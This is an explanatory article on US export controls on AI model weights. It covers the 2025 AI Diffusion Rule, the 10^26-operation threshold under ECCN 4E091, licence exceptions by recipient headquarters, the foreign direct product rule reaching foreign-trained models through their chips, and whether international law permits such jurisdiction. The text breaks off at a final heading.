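# Export controls on AI model weights: can jurisdiction follow the trained model?

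## What are model weights, and when does US export law apply to them?

Export controls on AI model weights are legal limits on sending a trained AI model to another country or to a foreign recipient. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with the weights file and suitable computers can run the model. The United States wrote the first such control in January 2025 as part of a longer rule about AI chips, the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", or AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports of civilian and dual-use (both civilian and military) items, issued the rule. BIS announced the rule's withdrawal in May 2025, never enforced it, and formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used a letter to restrict two named models from the US developer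 Anthropic for 18 days.

A company can train a model in one country, store its weights in a second and serve users in a third. Export law has long dealt with goods that leave one country for another, whereas a file can be copied to a new country while the original stays where it was.

### From training run to file

A large language model is a long chain of multiplications and additions. The program converts text to numbers and combines them with the weights, layer after layer, to produce a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The legal definition of a weight is close to the engineering one. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, quotes BIS's definition of a weight as a numerical parameter that "helps determine the model's outputs in response to inputs". Engineers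 use "parameter" and "weight" almost interchangeably.

Training sets these numbers. They start out random, so the model's first predictions are noise. The training program takes a passage of text, compares the model's prediction for each next token with the actual token, and computes which direction of change in each weight would have reduced the error. It then adjusts each weight slightly in that direction, replacing w with w − η · ∂L/∂w, where L is the error and η is a small step size. A frontier model trains on trillions of tokens, using thousands of chips over weeks or months. Developers then adjust the same numbers in further rounds, called post-training, on smaller and more carefully chosen data. An engineer can learn almost nothing from a single weight. When the run ends, the developer saves the numbers to disk.

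Running the finished model is called inference. It uses much the same arithmetic as training, but the weights stay fixed. The program computes a next token, adds it to the text, and repeats. Someone who types a question into a chatbot sends text to a data centre and gets text back, so they can use the model without the weights ever leaving the provider's machines.

Since the file is a store of numbers, its size follows from one multiplication:

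file size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

The second term depends on how precisely the developer stores each number. A 16-bit number takes two bytes, an 8-bit number takes one, and a 4-bit number takes half a byte. Developers of closed models generally don't publish their parameter counts, so the example here is Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, gives 2.8 trillion parameters. At 8 bits each, that is 2.8 × 10^12 × 1 byte, or about 2.8 terabytes, the file size used as the example throughout. At 16 bits it would be 5.6 terabytes, and at 4 bits 1.4.

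Kimi K3 offers a check on the formula because its weights are public. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reported that Moonshot put them on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, on 27 July 2026, free to download and modify. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes the model as the largest open-weight release up to then, "open-weight" meaning that the developer has published the weights. The blogger Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes, well under 2.8 terabytes. It is smaller because Moonshot stores most of the weights at 4 bits. The average is about 4.5 bits per parameter, mainly because Moonshot keeps some parts of the model at higher precision, such as the attention layers, which NVIDIA (2026) lists at 16 bits. A model's file size therefore depends on the precision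 at which its weights are stored, and 2.8 terabytes is a high estimate for Kimi K3.

Kimi K3 also illustrates how much more computation training takes than inference. NVIDIA tested its own repackaged version on eight chips, and loading the model took about 18 minutes. Kimi K3 is a "mixture of experts" model. Each token passes through only 16 of 896 blocks of weights, so about 104 billion of the 2.8 trillion parameters are active for any one token. By a common rule of thumb, inference takes two arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, and training takes six. A thousand-token answer from Kimi K3 therefore takes roughly 2 × 10^14 operations. The January 2025 control began at 10^26 training operations, about as many as half a trillion such answers would take.

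### How an item comes under the regulations

BIS regulates exports through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Their statutory basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises the regulation of exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items "subject to U.S. jurisdiction", according to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Most of the difficulty lies in determining what falls under that jurisdiction. An item is "subject to the EAR" if BIS has jurisdiction over it, but many such items can be moved without a licence.

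BIS's *Part 734* sets out how items become subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Items in the United States are subject to the EAR, even if they are only passing through from one foreign country to another. A model trained in France is therefore covered while a copy is on a server in Virginia, unless its developer has published it. US-origin items are subject to the EAR wherever they are, so weights that an American company trains in Texas remain covered when it copies them to Dublin.

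A foreign-made item can also be subject to the EAR if controlled US content makes up more than a set share of its value, called the "de minimis" level. The limit is 25 per cent for most destinations and 10 per cent for a few countries under the strictest US controls. Suppose a German firm sells a program for €1,000 that includes €200 of controlled US software. The US share is 20 per cent, so the EAR would cover a sale to Iran but not one to Brazil. For some items, BIS allows no minimum. For example, foreign encryption technology that incorporates controlled US encryption technology is subject to the EAR however small the US share.

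The last route requires no American content. Under a foreign direct product rule, an item made abroad is subject to the EAR if it was produced with specified US technology or software, or by a plant that derives from such technology or has a major component that does. The familiar example is a chip made in Taiwan on equipment derived from US technology. There are several of these rules, and most apply only to items going to particular countries or companies. The AI Diffusion Rule added one for model weights, which treats the AI chips used to produce the weights like the factory equipment used to produce chips.

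Technology and software fall outside the EAR once they are "published", meaning available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination. Posting them on an open website counts. Results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish are also outside the EAR, but they can become subject to it once a company decides to keep them proprietary. However, BIS still controls some published encryption software, as well as computer files posted online that are ready to feed into a machine to make a gun frame.

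### Exports, licences and the control list

Once an item is subject to the EAR, BIS looks at what someone proposes to do with it. The terms for these activities are easier to follow with an industrial example, such as a high-performance pump from an Ohio factory and the controlled technical drawings for making it.

An export is any shipment or transmission out of the United States. The factory exports when it trucks the pump to a customer in Toronto or emails the drawings there. If the customer sends the pump on to Brazil, that is a reexport, a shipment from one foreign country to another, and US law still applies. If the customer instead sells the pump to another firm in Toronto, that is a transfer (in-country), a change of end user or end use within one foreign country.

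A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on US soil. BIS treats it as an export to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, even though nothing has left the United States. An Ohio engineer who shows controlled drawings to a visiting Indian colleague has therefore exported them to India. The University of Pittsburgh warns its researchers that a demonstration or an oral briefing in the laboratory can count as a deemed export. US permanent residents and people with certain protected status are not considered foreign persons. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, typical users of deemed export licences include universities, research institutes, biochemical firms, and the medical and computer sectors. The rule covers source code, the form of a program that people can read, but not object code, the form that machines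 run.

Whether any of these acts needs permission depends partly on the item's Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN, its code on the US control list. The first digit gives the broad field and the letter gives the type of item: A for equipment, D for software, E for technology. An ordinary laptop usually falls under 5A992, an entry for mass-market products with encryption. An item that is subject to the EAR but has no entry of its own, such as a stapler, is labeled EAR99. In 2025, BIS created entry 4E091 for the weights of advanced closed models, meaning models whose developers keep the weights private. The 4 stands for computers. BIS classed weights as technology (E) rather than software, which matters because a person can export technology by showing it to someone.

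A licence is BIS's permission for a particular transaction or set of transactions. To send its pump to a buyer in Vietnam, the Ohio factory might have to apply for a licence, name the buyer and the intended use, and wait for a decision. BIS often announces in advance how it is likely to decide, with a "presumption of approval" for some destinations and a "presumption of denial" for others. A licence exception lets an exporter proceed without applying, provided the transaction meets set conditions. An engineer who takes a work laptop to a trade fair in Berlin and brings it home can normally rely on the exception for temporary exports.

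BIS applied export law to things without physical form for decades before it applied that law to weights. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defined a reexport as an actual "shipment or transmission" from one foreign country to another, and the University of Pittsburgh's guidance for staff lists telephone conversations, faxes and internet postings as ways to export. Encryption software is the closest precedent for weights. Under BIS's encryption rules, which still mention electronic bulletin boards, making controlled code available for download from abroad is itself an export unless the person who posts it takes adequate precautions against unauthorised transfer. Oddly, the same rules exclude encryption source code printed in a book from the EAR but cover identical code on a disk.

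### Connecting factors

Every route into the EAR rests on some fact that ties the item to the United States. Lawyers call such a fact a connecting factor, meaning one that links a case to one state's law rather than another's. The main facts about a pump usually point to one or two countries, but those about a model can point to several. For example, a company with its headquarters in Paris could train a model in a Norwegian data centre on American-designed chips, store the weights in Singapore and give a copy to a bank in Brazil.

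The place of training is the country where the computers that produced the weights were located, here Norway. The place of storage is any country where a copy of the weights is physically stored, so a model can have several. The recipient is the person or company that obtains the weights or, in a broader version, the use of the model. A state can consider the recipient's location, citizenship or headquarters. The developer's nationality is the home country of the company that made the model, or of that company's ultimate parent. The chips used are a connecting factor when a state claims jurisdiction over the model because its own technology went into the hardware, wherever the hardware ran.

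US rules have drawn on most of these. The AI Diffusion Rule, archived in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), combined the location of the recipient's headquarters with conditions on storage, and claimed jurisdiction over models trained abroad on the basis of the chips used. The June 2026 restriction depended on the recipient. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. A rule on remote access to chips, in force since 19 November 2026, applies based on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

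In the imagined case, France, Norway, Singapore, Brazil and the United States could each cite a fact that supports its claim to jurisdiction. If the Brazilian bank then copies the file to a sixth country, which of the five, if any, can still enforce its law?

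## Which models did the AI Diffusion Rule control, and who could receive them?

If a foreign customer asked an American developer for a copy of a model's weights, the AI Diffusion Rule would have required the developer to determine whether the control list covered those weights and, if so, whether that customer could receive them. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the text of the rule in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, sets out the criteria for both. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but Morrison Foerster reported that BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule.

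The document has two parts, which sometimes conflict. The preamble, about a dozen pages long, explains what BIS wanted and why. The amendments that follow change the Code of Federal Regulations, and only they bind exporters. Some law firms' summaries follow the preamble where the two parts differ, so the firms contradict one another on points as basic as the threshold. BIS also posted an advance copy online, but according to its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the Federal Register version prevails.

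### Does the entry cover the model?

ECCN 4E091 covers the weights of an AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. BIS defined operations as the arithmetic used in pre-training, the first phase, and in all later training, including fine-tuning. Collecting and cleaning data does not count. The total is the arithmetic that the training requires, so it does not depend on the hardware or on how much of the time the chips are idle.

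BIS showed how to count with a toy network, a single layer in which each of I inputs connects to each of O outputs, giving N = I × O weights. Running one training example forward through the layer takes a multiplication and an addition for each weight, or 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to correct the weights, takes twice as many, 4N. Each example therefore costs 6N operations, and a data set of D examples costs

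operations = 6 × N × D

For a language model, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with one trillion parameters reaches the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens, since 6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13 is about 10^26. A model with half as many parameters would need twice as many tokens to reach it.

For mixture-of-experts models such as Kimi K3, N in the formula should be the number of active parameters, because each token uses only some of the weights. Kimi K3 has about 104 billion active parameters, so a closed model of the same design would reach 10^26 operations only after training on some 160 trillion tokens. An officer who mistakenly used the full 2.8 trillion parameters would put that point at about 6 trillion tokens.

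A developer might also try to keep the count down by having a larger model write the training text for a smaller one. BIS anticipated this. If more than a tenth of the training operations are spent on unpublished text from a single model, the developer must add the operations used to write that text. If that model's weights are also unpublished, the developer must add the operations used to train it. Say a lab trains a new model with 3 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of them on private text from an older closed model that took 8 × 10^25 to train. The new model alone is well below the threshold, but the two together come to 1.1 × 10^26, plus the operations used to write the text, so the entry covers the new model. The rule's wording probably also covers much reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own answers.

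The control list, whose wording governs, sets the threshold at "10^26 or more" operations. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) uses the same wording, while Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* and King & Spalding say "more than" 10^26. BIS used both phrases in the preamble. In practice, few developers could count operations precisely enough for the difference to matter.

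Publishing the weights takes a model out of the entry, however large it is. BIS extended this exclusion to closed models built on published ones, provided the extra training stays within a limit. Note 1 to the entry sets that limit at 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of a second figure defined in Note 2, whichever is higher. BIS mistakenly gave 2 × 10^25 in the preamble, so a company that added 2.2 × 10^25 operations to a published model would stay within the regulation's limit but might exceed the preamble's. The regulation governs, and its number makes more sense because it is exactly a quarter of 10^26. A model that exceeds the limit is controlled only if its total training also reaches 10^26 operations.

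### The moving floor

BIS saw little point in controlling a closed model when anyone could download a better one. Note 2 therefore excludes from the entry any closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model using the most efficient published training methods. The working threshold is 10^26 operations or that number, whichever is larger. If matching the best published model would take 3 × 10^26 operations, the entry does not control a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26, but one trained with 4 × 10^26 needs a licence or an exception.

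The floor, F, can only rise. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to match a given model, which would normally lower F and bring some exempt models back under control. To give exporters certainty, BIS provided that F should not fall for this reason. When it wrote the rule, BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the floor probably had no effect at first.

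BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the press release for the rule, describes the exempt models as closed models "less powerful" than the best open ones. That describes the aim accurately, but the test compares operations rather than power. If F were 3 × 10^26, the entry would cover a model that a wasteful developer trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, even if it were worse than the best published model. It would not cover a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations by a developer whose secret, more efficient methods let it beat every published model. The second case is more awkward for BIS, which wrote in the preamble that closed developers had such proprietary methods.

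An officer also could not look F up, because it depends on which published model is most capable, judged by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", and BIS named no benchmarks. The officer could classify the model using BIS guidance or, if one had been published, a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. Otherwise, the developer could ask BIS for a ruling.

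### Who could receive the weights?

Section 742.6(a)(13) required a licence for every export, reexport and in-country transfer of weights within the entry, whatever the country. Sending a copy to Toronto or London needed permission, just as sending one to Moscow did. The rule distinguished between recipients mainly through exceptions to this requirement.

The only licence exception open to weights was Artificial Intelligence Authorization, or AIA, in § 740.27. It let exporters send controlled weights, without applying for a licence, to companies that were headquartered in an AI Authorization country or had an ultimate parent headquartered in one. These countries were the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Norway, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand and ten members of the European Union (France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden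 and Finland). BIS wrote that their governments had taken measures against diversion, meaning the passing on of controlled items to forbidden users, and that firms there could be expected to put advanced AI to good use. The list left out 17 of the EU's 27 members, and Gibson Dunn pointed out that Israel and Singapore were also missing.

The exception, AIA, had two conditions. The recipient could not be in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. Gibson Dunn's list of the group includes China, Russia and Iran, but also Cyprus, an EU member. The weights also had to stay in a facility that met US security standards, whether the copy was in Paris or Nairobi. Chip exporters had to obtain a certificate from the customer and, for large orders, file it with BIS. BIS required neither step for weights, so a developer could send a controlled model abroad under AIA without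 telling the government, as long as it kept records.

BIS's press release described AIA as an exception for exports "by companies headquartered in" the United States and its partners, and Gibson Dunn used almost the same words. The regulation instead covers exports "to entities headquartered" there. Both wordings lead to the same result when an American company copies its own weights to its own data centre abroad. But if the company sells a copy to an Indian firm, the press release seems to allow the export, while the regulation does not.

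Anyone outside the exception had to apply for a licence, and BIS gave conflicting accounts of how it would review applications. On one page of the preamble, it said a presumption of denial would apply to "every license application" involving these weights. On the next, it limited that presumption to destinations off the list and applied a presumption of approval to those on it, which is the policy in Gibson Dunn's table. The binding provision, § 742.6(b)(14), differs from both. It sets a presumption of denial for end users that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, outside the AI Authorization countries, and no presumption for anyone else. The regulation's presumption of approval for the listed countries applies only to chips.

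The presumption of denial also had a gap. A French company's Shanghai office could not use AIA, because China is in Group D:5. But because the company is headquartered in France, a licence application would not have faced the presumption in § 742.6(b)(14). BIS could still have refused the licence, and almost certainly would have, but based on its judgement of the case rather than on a presumption.

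### Three customers

If a French bank wanted a copy of a covered model for its servers in Paris, the worldwide licence requirement would apply, but so would the exception, because the bank is headquartered in France and the servers are outside the embargoed countries. If the data centre met the security standards, the developer could send the file without applying for a licence. For customers like this one, the licence requirement mattered mainly because it let BIS impose those standards.

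If an Indian software company in Bengaluru had asked for the same file, the developer would have had to apply for a license, and BIS would have presumed denial. India was not under a US arms embargo, but it was not an AI Authorization country either. Keeping the copy in a secure building in Paris would not have helped, because the test depended on where the company was headquartered. The same presumption would have applied to a Polish or Portuguese firm. All of these companies could still have used the model over the internet, because BIS placed no new restrictions on that kind of access.

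Under AIA, the French bank can have a copy at its own office in Bengaluru if the facility meets the standards. The bank can therefore keep the model in the same city, and in principle the same data centre, as an Indian company that cannot have it. BIS did not explain why a French firm's copy in India should be safer than an Indian firm's copy in France. Presumably it expected the French government to hold French companies to account wherever they operate.

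The test is less clear when a company's headquarters and ultimate parent are in different countries. Suppose the Paris company belongs to an Indian group. Section 740.27(a)(3) makes the exception available to entities with either their headquarters or their ultimate parent in a listed country, so the Paris company qualifies through its headquarters. In the preamble, however, BIS wrote that nobody could use AIA for a company whose ultimate parent was outside the list. The regulation imposes that limit on chips but does not clearly repeat it for weights. A cautious officer would have asked BIS before sending anything, knowing that an application for such a company would face a presumption of denial.

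### Foreign employees

Because of the deemed export rule, a worldwide licence requirement would also have caused problems inside American laboratories, where many engineers are foreign. In § 742.6(a)(13), BIS exempted deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of any nationality if their company had its headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in an AI Authorization country. A Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of an American developer could work with the weights without a licence, although the company could not send the same file to a firm in China.

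In the preamble, BIS described an exemption for anyone such a company employs, but the regulation exempts only "permanent regular employees", a term BIS took from an older section of the EAR. The exemption would probably not have covered a visiting academic or a summer intern, so the developer would have needed a licence to give that person access.

### Why BIS wanted the control

BIS based its case for the controls on what someone could do with a very capable model. It cited an assessment by the Director of National Intelligence that AI could support advanced military and intelligence uses and powerful cyberattacks, help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, and aid mass surveillance. The Department of Homeland Security had reached a similar view about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

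The argument for controlling weights was that they are the hard part of an advanced model to obtain. Much of the design and code behind these models is public, and rivals can often reverse-engineer the rest. But training the weights takes thousands of advanced chips, and a rival without those chips needs someone else's weights, so BIS paired this control with tighter rules on chips. Having the weights also makes it easier to remove the safeguards that stop a chatbot from helping someone make, say, a nerve agent.

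Weights are also easy to copy. BIS argued that after a single leak it would be difficult to stop a model from spreading, and that a terrorist group with the file could keep the model's full capabilities permanently. For this reason, it applied the presumption of denial and attached conditions even to exports to allies. It wanted the weights of the most advanced American models to be stored abroad "only under stringent security conditions".

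BIS was willing to let some models leave the United States because it accepted that American developers might need copies in foreign data centres to serve customers there well, and that foreign firms would find uses that American ones would miss. It also hoped that a slower, staged release would give governments time to understand each generation of models before the weights spread.

### Are operations a good measure of danger?

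The control treated the amount of computation used to train a model as a sign of danger. In a comment to BIS, also posted to an online forum, Christopher Kanan (2025), an AI researcher at the University of Rochester, said that the regulation and its 10^26 threshold seemed "misguided".

ECCN 4E091's threshold of 10^26 operations could exclude a kind of model that BIS itself cited as a weapons risk. BIS described a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences that could help non-experts make a weapon cheaply. Specialised models of this kind are usually much smaller than general-purpose ones and can fall far short of 10^26 operations. ECCN 4E091 had no lower threshold for them, although President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had set a reporting threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general one.

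BIS anticipated the general objection. It called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and cited evidence that, for a fixed architecture, more compute goes with better results. It conceded that better measures might appear and promised to consider them. This argument is sound within its limits, but it concerns general performance, and a model that is mediocre overall can still be dangerous in one field. The fixed-architecture condition is also a serious limitation over several years, because designs change and the same number of operations yields more capability.

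BIS had a better argument for the threshold it chose. A control on models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would have achieved little, because developers had already stored such models all over the world and foreign suppliers offered them too. Government experts expected the next generation, at about 10^26, to make dangerous activities significantly easier. On this view, the threshold marked the point above which a control could still work, whether or not everything below it was safe. That explains why BIS did not choose a lower general threshold, but not why it left out a separate one for closed biological models.

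Counting operations also lets a company know before training begins that it will need a licence, because developers have set a compute budget by then. A test of dangerous capabilities, by contrast, needs a finished model and some agreement on what to test. BIS still needed some measure of capability, because applying the moving floor meant deciding which published model was the most capable. The rule relied on benchmarks for that.

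## How did the rule reach models trained outside the United States?

The bank in Paris and the software company in Bengaluru were asking an American developer for a copy of its model. If a French or Emirati developer had trained the model at home, BIS could not have controlled it under ECCN 4E091 alone, because a control list entry applies only to items that are subject to the EAR. To cover such models, BIS added a new foreign direct product rule, § 734.9(l), which extended US jurisdiction to weights based on the chips used to produce them.

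The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in the preamble that many foreign developers were training advanced models, or intended to, on chips made with US technology. It saw no reason to treat those models differently from American ones, because a model that could help someone plan a cyberattack was equally dangerous wherever it was trained.

### The test, step by step

If a company in Lyon trains a closed model with 3 × 10^26 operations, the model is above the threshold and its weights fall within 4E091. The next condition is that a "complete plant" outside the United States, or a "major component" of one, produced the weights. These are terms for factories, but BIS said in the preamble that it would count chips, servers and other electronic equipment as major components. The Lyon data centre therefore qualifies, as does a single server inside it.

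That equipment must be subject to the EAR and fall under one of nine entries on the control list. Entry 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. The other seven cover chips, computers and encryption products that reach similar performance but have another main classification. The nine entries cover top-end Nvidia chips but not the processors in office laptops.

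The last condition concerns where the weights are going. Section 734.9(l) names "any location worldwide", so every shipment meets it.

Weights that pass this test are subject to the EAR and to the worldwide licence requirement for 4E091. The Lyon company could keep and use its model in Lyon without permission, because that is not an export, reexport or transfer. Sending a copy to Tokyo would be a reexport under US law, even though no American person or place was involved.

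BIS seems to have made a drafting error in § 734.9(l). It refers the reader to § 742.6(b)(10) for the licensing policy on foreign-made weights, but that paragraph is about chips and measures quantities in processing power. The policy for weights is in § 742.6(b)(14). BIS almost certainly meant (b)(14), because it wrote in the preamble that foreign weights would get the same treatment as American ones.

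### One foreign direct product rule on top of another

The chips in Lyon must also fall under US law. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but factories in Taiwan make most of them, so they are usually foreign-made items. The older foreign direct product rule for chips, § 734.9(h), covers a listed chip if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose equipment is a direct product of such technology. The rules therefore link American technology to a machine in a Taiwanese factory, then to a chip made there, and then to the model weights in Lyon.

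Until January 2025, this chain often would not have reached the weights. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) explains that the chip rule applied only to chips bound for certain country groups, which include China, Russia and the Gulf states but not France. A chip flown directly from Taiwan to Lyon might not have been subject to the EAR, and in that case neither would weights trained on it. BIS extended the chip rule to all destinations in the same document that created the rule for weights. It is less clear whether the extended rule covers chips that had already reached Lyon, because the rule depends on a chip's destination and an installed chip no longer has one.

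The two rules also differ in what they require. A chip can come under US law because American technology or software was used directly to make it, regardless of which factory produced it. Section 734.9(l) covers model weights only on the basis of the hardware used to train them, so if the Lyon company ran American training code on hardware outside the nine entries, the resulting model would not meet the test.

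### The data centre as a factory

In *The Parting Blow*, lawyers at the firm ArentFox Schiff responded to § 734.9(l) with some weariness: "And why not have yet another one?" Unlike its predecessors, the rule treated a data centre as a factory and a trained model as the factory's product.

Training a model is like making chips in that both require scarce and expensive machines. But a data centre, unlike a chip factory, can also be used for unrelated work such as weather forecasting. A model file, unlike a chip, can also be copied and sent out any number of times, and every copy has the same legal status as the original.

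Section 734.9(l) also sets no minimum share, unlike the de minimis rule. Weights contain no American parts to value, and § 734.9(l) has no substitute measure, such as the proportion of training done on listed chips. The text does not settle whether the rule would cover the Lyon company's weights if it did 90 per cent of its training on unlisted hardware and the rest on Nvidia chips. BIS could argue that listed equipment had produced the final weights, and the company could reply that most of the work was done on unlisted hardware.

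A note to § 734.9(l) extends the rule to foreign-made weights that someone later trains further or modifies, including by fine-tuning (a form of post-training) or quantisation (storing each number in fewer bits). Either process can change most of the numbers in the file, so without the note a developer might have argued that the result was a new item. BIS added in the preamble that the hardware used for the later work makes no difference, so a model trained on Nvidia chips would still be covered if a company finished it on other chips.

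The 2025 control therefore still depended on where and how a model was trained, even though it applied to a file. The United States had jurisdiction over the weights because of the chips used to train them, and that jurisdiction extended to every copy. Whether a copy needed a licence depended on who received it and where they kept it.

### Three developers

Suppose first that an American developer rents a data centre in Norway and trains a covered model there on Nvidia chips. Section 734.9(l) covers the weights whether or not they count as US-origin. The developer needs no licence to bring them to the United States, because that is not a reexport. It can also copy them to its own servers in Ireland under the exception for companies headquartered in AI Authorization countries, provided the servers meet the security standards. An application for a licence to sell a copy to the company in Bengaluru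 would face a presumption of denial. The developer is in much the same position as if it had trained the model in Texas, so training abroad does not help it avoid the controls.

Oddly, the security conditions attached to the exception do not apply to the copy that stays in Norway after training. That copy has not moved, so the developer needs no exception for it. The conditions might still apply through the terms on which the data centre obtained its chips.

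The rule would have had more effect on a company in Abu Dhabi that trained a covered model there on Nvidia chips. The weights would have been subject to the EAR even if no American had worked on the model and no copy had entered the United States. Because the United Arab Emirates was not an AI Authorization country, the company would have had to apply to BIS, and expect a refusal, to put a copy in its own Cairo office or give one to another firm in Abu Dhabi. It could have sent the model to the bank in Paris without applying, because the exception depended on who received the weights, not who sent them.

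The rule can reach a Chinese company that trains on Chinese chips, depending on how those chips were made. A chip designed and manufactured in China can still be subject to the EAR if its factory used equipment derived from US technology. If the chip also performs well enough to fall under one of the nine entries, weights trained on it meet the test. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) reports that in May 2025 BIS warned of possible export control violations tied to the use of Ascend AI chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

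On that reading, one Chinese company would need American permission to give its model to another company in the same city. BIS would presumably have refused, but had no practical way to stop the transfer. The rule could have mattered more to a data centre in Singapore that was offered a copy and did other business with American suppliers. § 734.9(l) would not apply if the chips were made without US technology or were too slow for the list. Whichever chips it used, the company could take its model outside the EAR by publishing the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.

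### Conditions on training itself

These controls apply once a model exists. BIS also set conditions on suppliers of computing power for training, whom it could identify more easily.

A foreign company could also train a model inside the United States through a subsidiary. Suppose the Bengaluru company has a subsidiary in California, which rents a cluster in Texas and trains a covered model there. The cloud provider gives the weights to an American customer in the United States, so nothing has been exported, but the subsidiary can then upload the file to India in an afternoon. BIS responded by adding an item to its list of "red flags", the warning signs that should make an exporter look more closely at a deal. Red flag 28 applies when a provider helps train a covered model for a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, outside the AI Authorization countries.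 The provider should ask whether the customer intends to export the model and, if so, should apply for a licence or tell the customer to apply.

A red flag is guidance and does not forbid the sale, but BIS warned that if the customer later exported the weights unlawfully, the provider might have aided and abetted the violation. BIS described the flag more narrowly in the preamble than in the regulation. The preamble refers to a cloud provider in the United States and a foreign company's US subsidiary, and Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* describes the flag the same way. The regulation has neither limit and applies to any "computing products or services" that help train such a model, so a provider with a data centre in Dublin would also have been wise to make inquiries.

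A provider can often tell from its bills that a customer might reach the threshold. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 20,000 chips perform 8 × 10^18 a second and reach 10^26 operations in about 145 days. The bills don't show whether the customer trained one large model or ten small ones, or whether it plans to publish the weights, so the provider would have to ask.

BIS was stricter with validated end users, the data centre owners it approves in advance to receive chips. The conditions for that status, which AGORA reproduces, barred them from training a covered model, "in whole or in part", outside the AI Authorization countries without permission, or from renting out computing power to train one for a company headquartered outside those countries without permission. Read literally, the second restriction applied wherever the computers were, including in the United States.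 An American cloud company with validated status would therefore have needed permission to take on a customer that a competitor without that status could accept after asking questions.

Validated end users could still run models anywhere they had approved data centres, and could fine-tune a covered model there with up to 25 per cent of the operations used to train the original. For a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, the allowance was 10^26, equal to the control's starting threshold. Because the condition did not define fine-tuning, a developer planning a run of 5 × 10^26 could have stopped in Norway after four-fifths of it, declared the model finished, and done the last fifth in Malaysia. BIS could have objected that this was training "in part", but the developer could plausibly have called it fine-tuning.

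Companies in AI Authorization countries that bought chips without a licence had to sign a similar promise not to rent them out to train covered models for customers that were located or headquartered outside those countries, or had a parent company outside them. So a French cloud company could buy Nvidia chips without a licence, but could not let the Bengaluru company train a frontier model on them unless BIS agreed.

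### Does international law allow this?

States normally regulate conduct on their territory and by their nationals. They sometimes also claim authority over conduct abroad that threatens their security or has serious effects at home, though how far they may do so is disputed. When the Abu Dhabi company sends its model to Cairo, neither territory nor nationality supports an American claim, so the United States would have to rely on the danger of the model or the origin of the chips.

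European governments rejected the second basis in 1982. That year, the Reagan administration restricted sales by American-owned companies abroad and by foreign firms using American technology, in an attempt to obstruct a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality, and that no known rule of international law lets a state claim authority over people abroad because of the goods they hold. A Dutch court required an American-owned company in the Netherlands to fill its order for the Soviet Union despite the ban, although that case depended on the company's ownership, not its technology. The administration lifted the restrictions that November.

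Defenders of foreign direct product rules usually argue that foreign firms accept them as a condition of using American technology. No firm has to buy a listed chip, and one that does can find out which restrictions apply. Defenders can also cite the 2020 case in which the United States used such a rule to cut Huawei off from chips made with American tools, and TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, stopped supplying it. But compliance is weak evidence that a claim of jurisdiction is lawful when the firms that comply need American equipment.

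The defence is also weaker for weights than for chips. A French cloud company that signs a certificate has clearly agreed to something, but a bank in Brazil that receives a copy of a copy of the weights may never have dealt with anyone who owned the chips. Nobody thinks that a car comes under US law because its German designers used computers with American processors. BIS's best answer is that a frontier model depends far more on the chips used to train it than a car does on the processors used to design it. BIS wrote that training with more than 10^26 operations was impossible without advanced chips, but this supports an American claim only as long as advanced chips depend on American technology.

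No court ruled on § 734.9(l), because BIS never enforced it. Morrison Foerster reports that industry and US partners and allies protested the impact of the AI Diffusion Rule, though probably more over chips than over foreign-trained weights. When BIS rescinded most of the rule in November 2026, it kept the worldwide reach of the older rule for chips and deleted ECCN 4E091. Without that entry, § 734.9(l) has nothing to apply to. The United States therefore still claims authority over foreign-made chips everywhere, but no longer over the models trained on them.

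### Proving which chips trained a file

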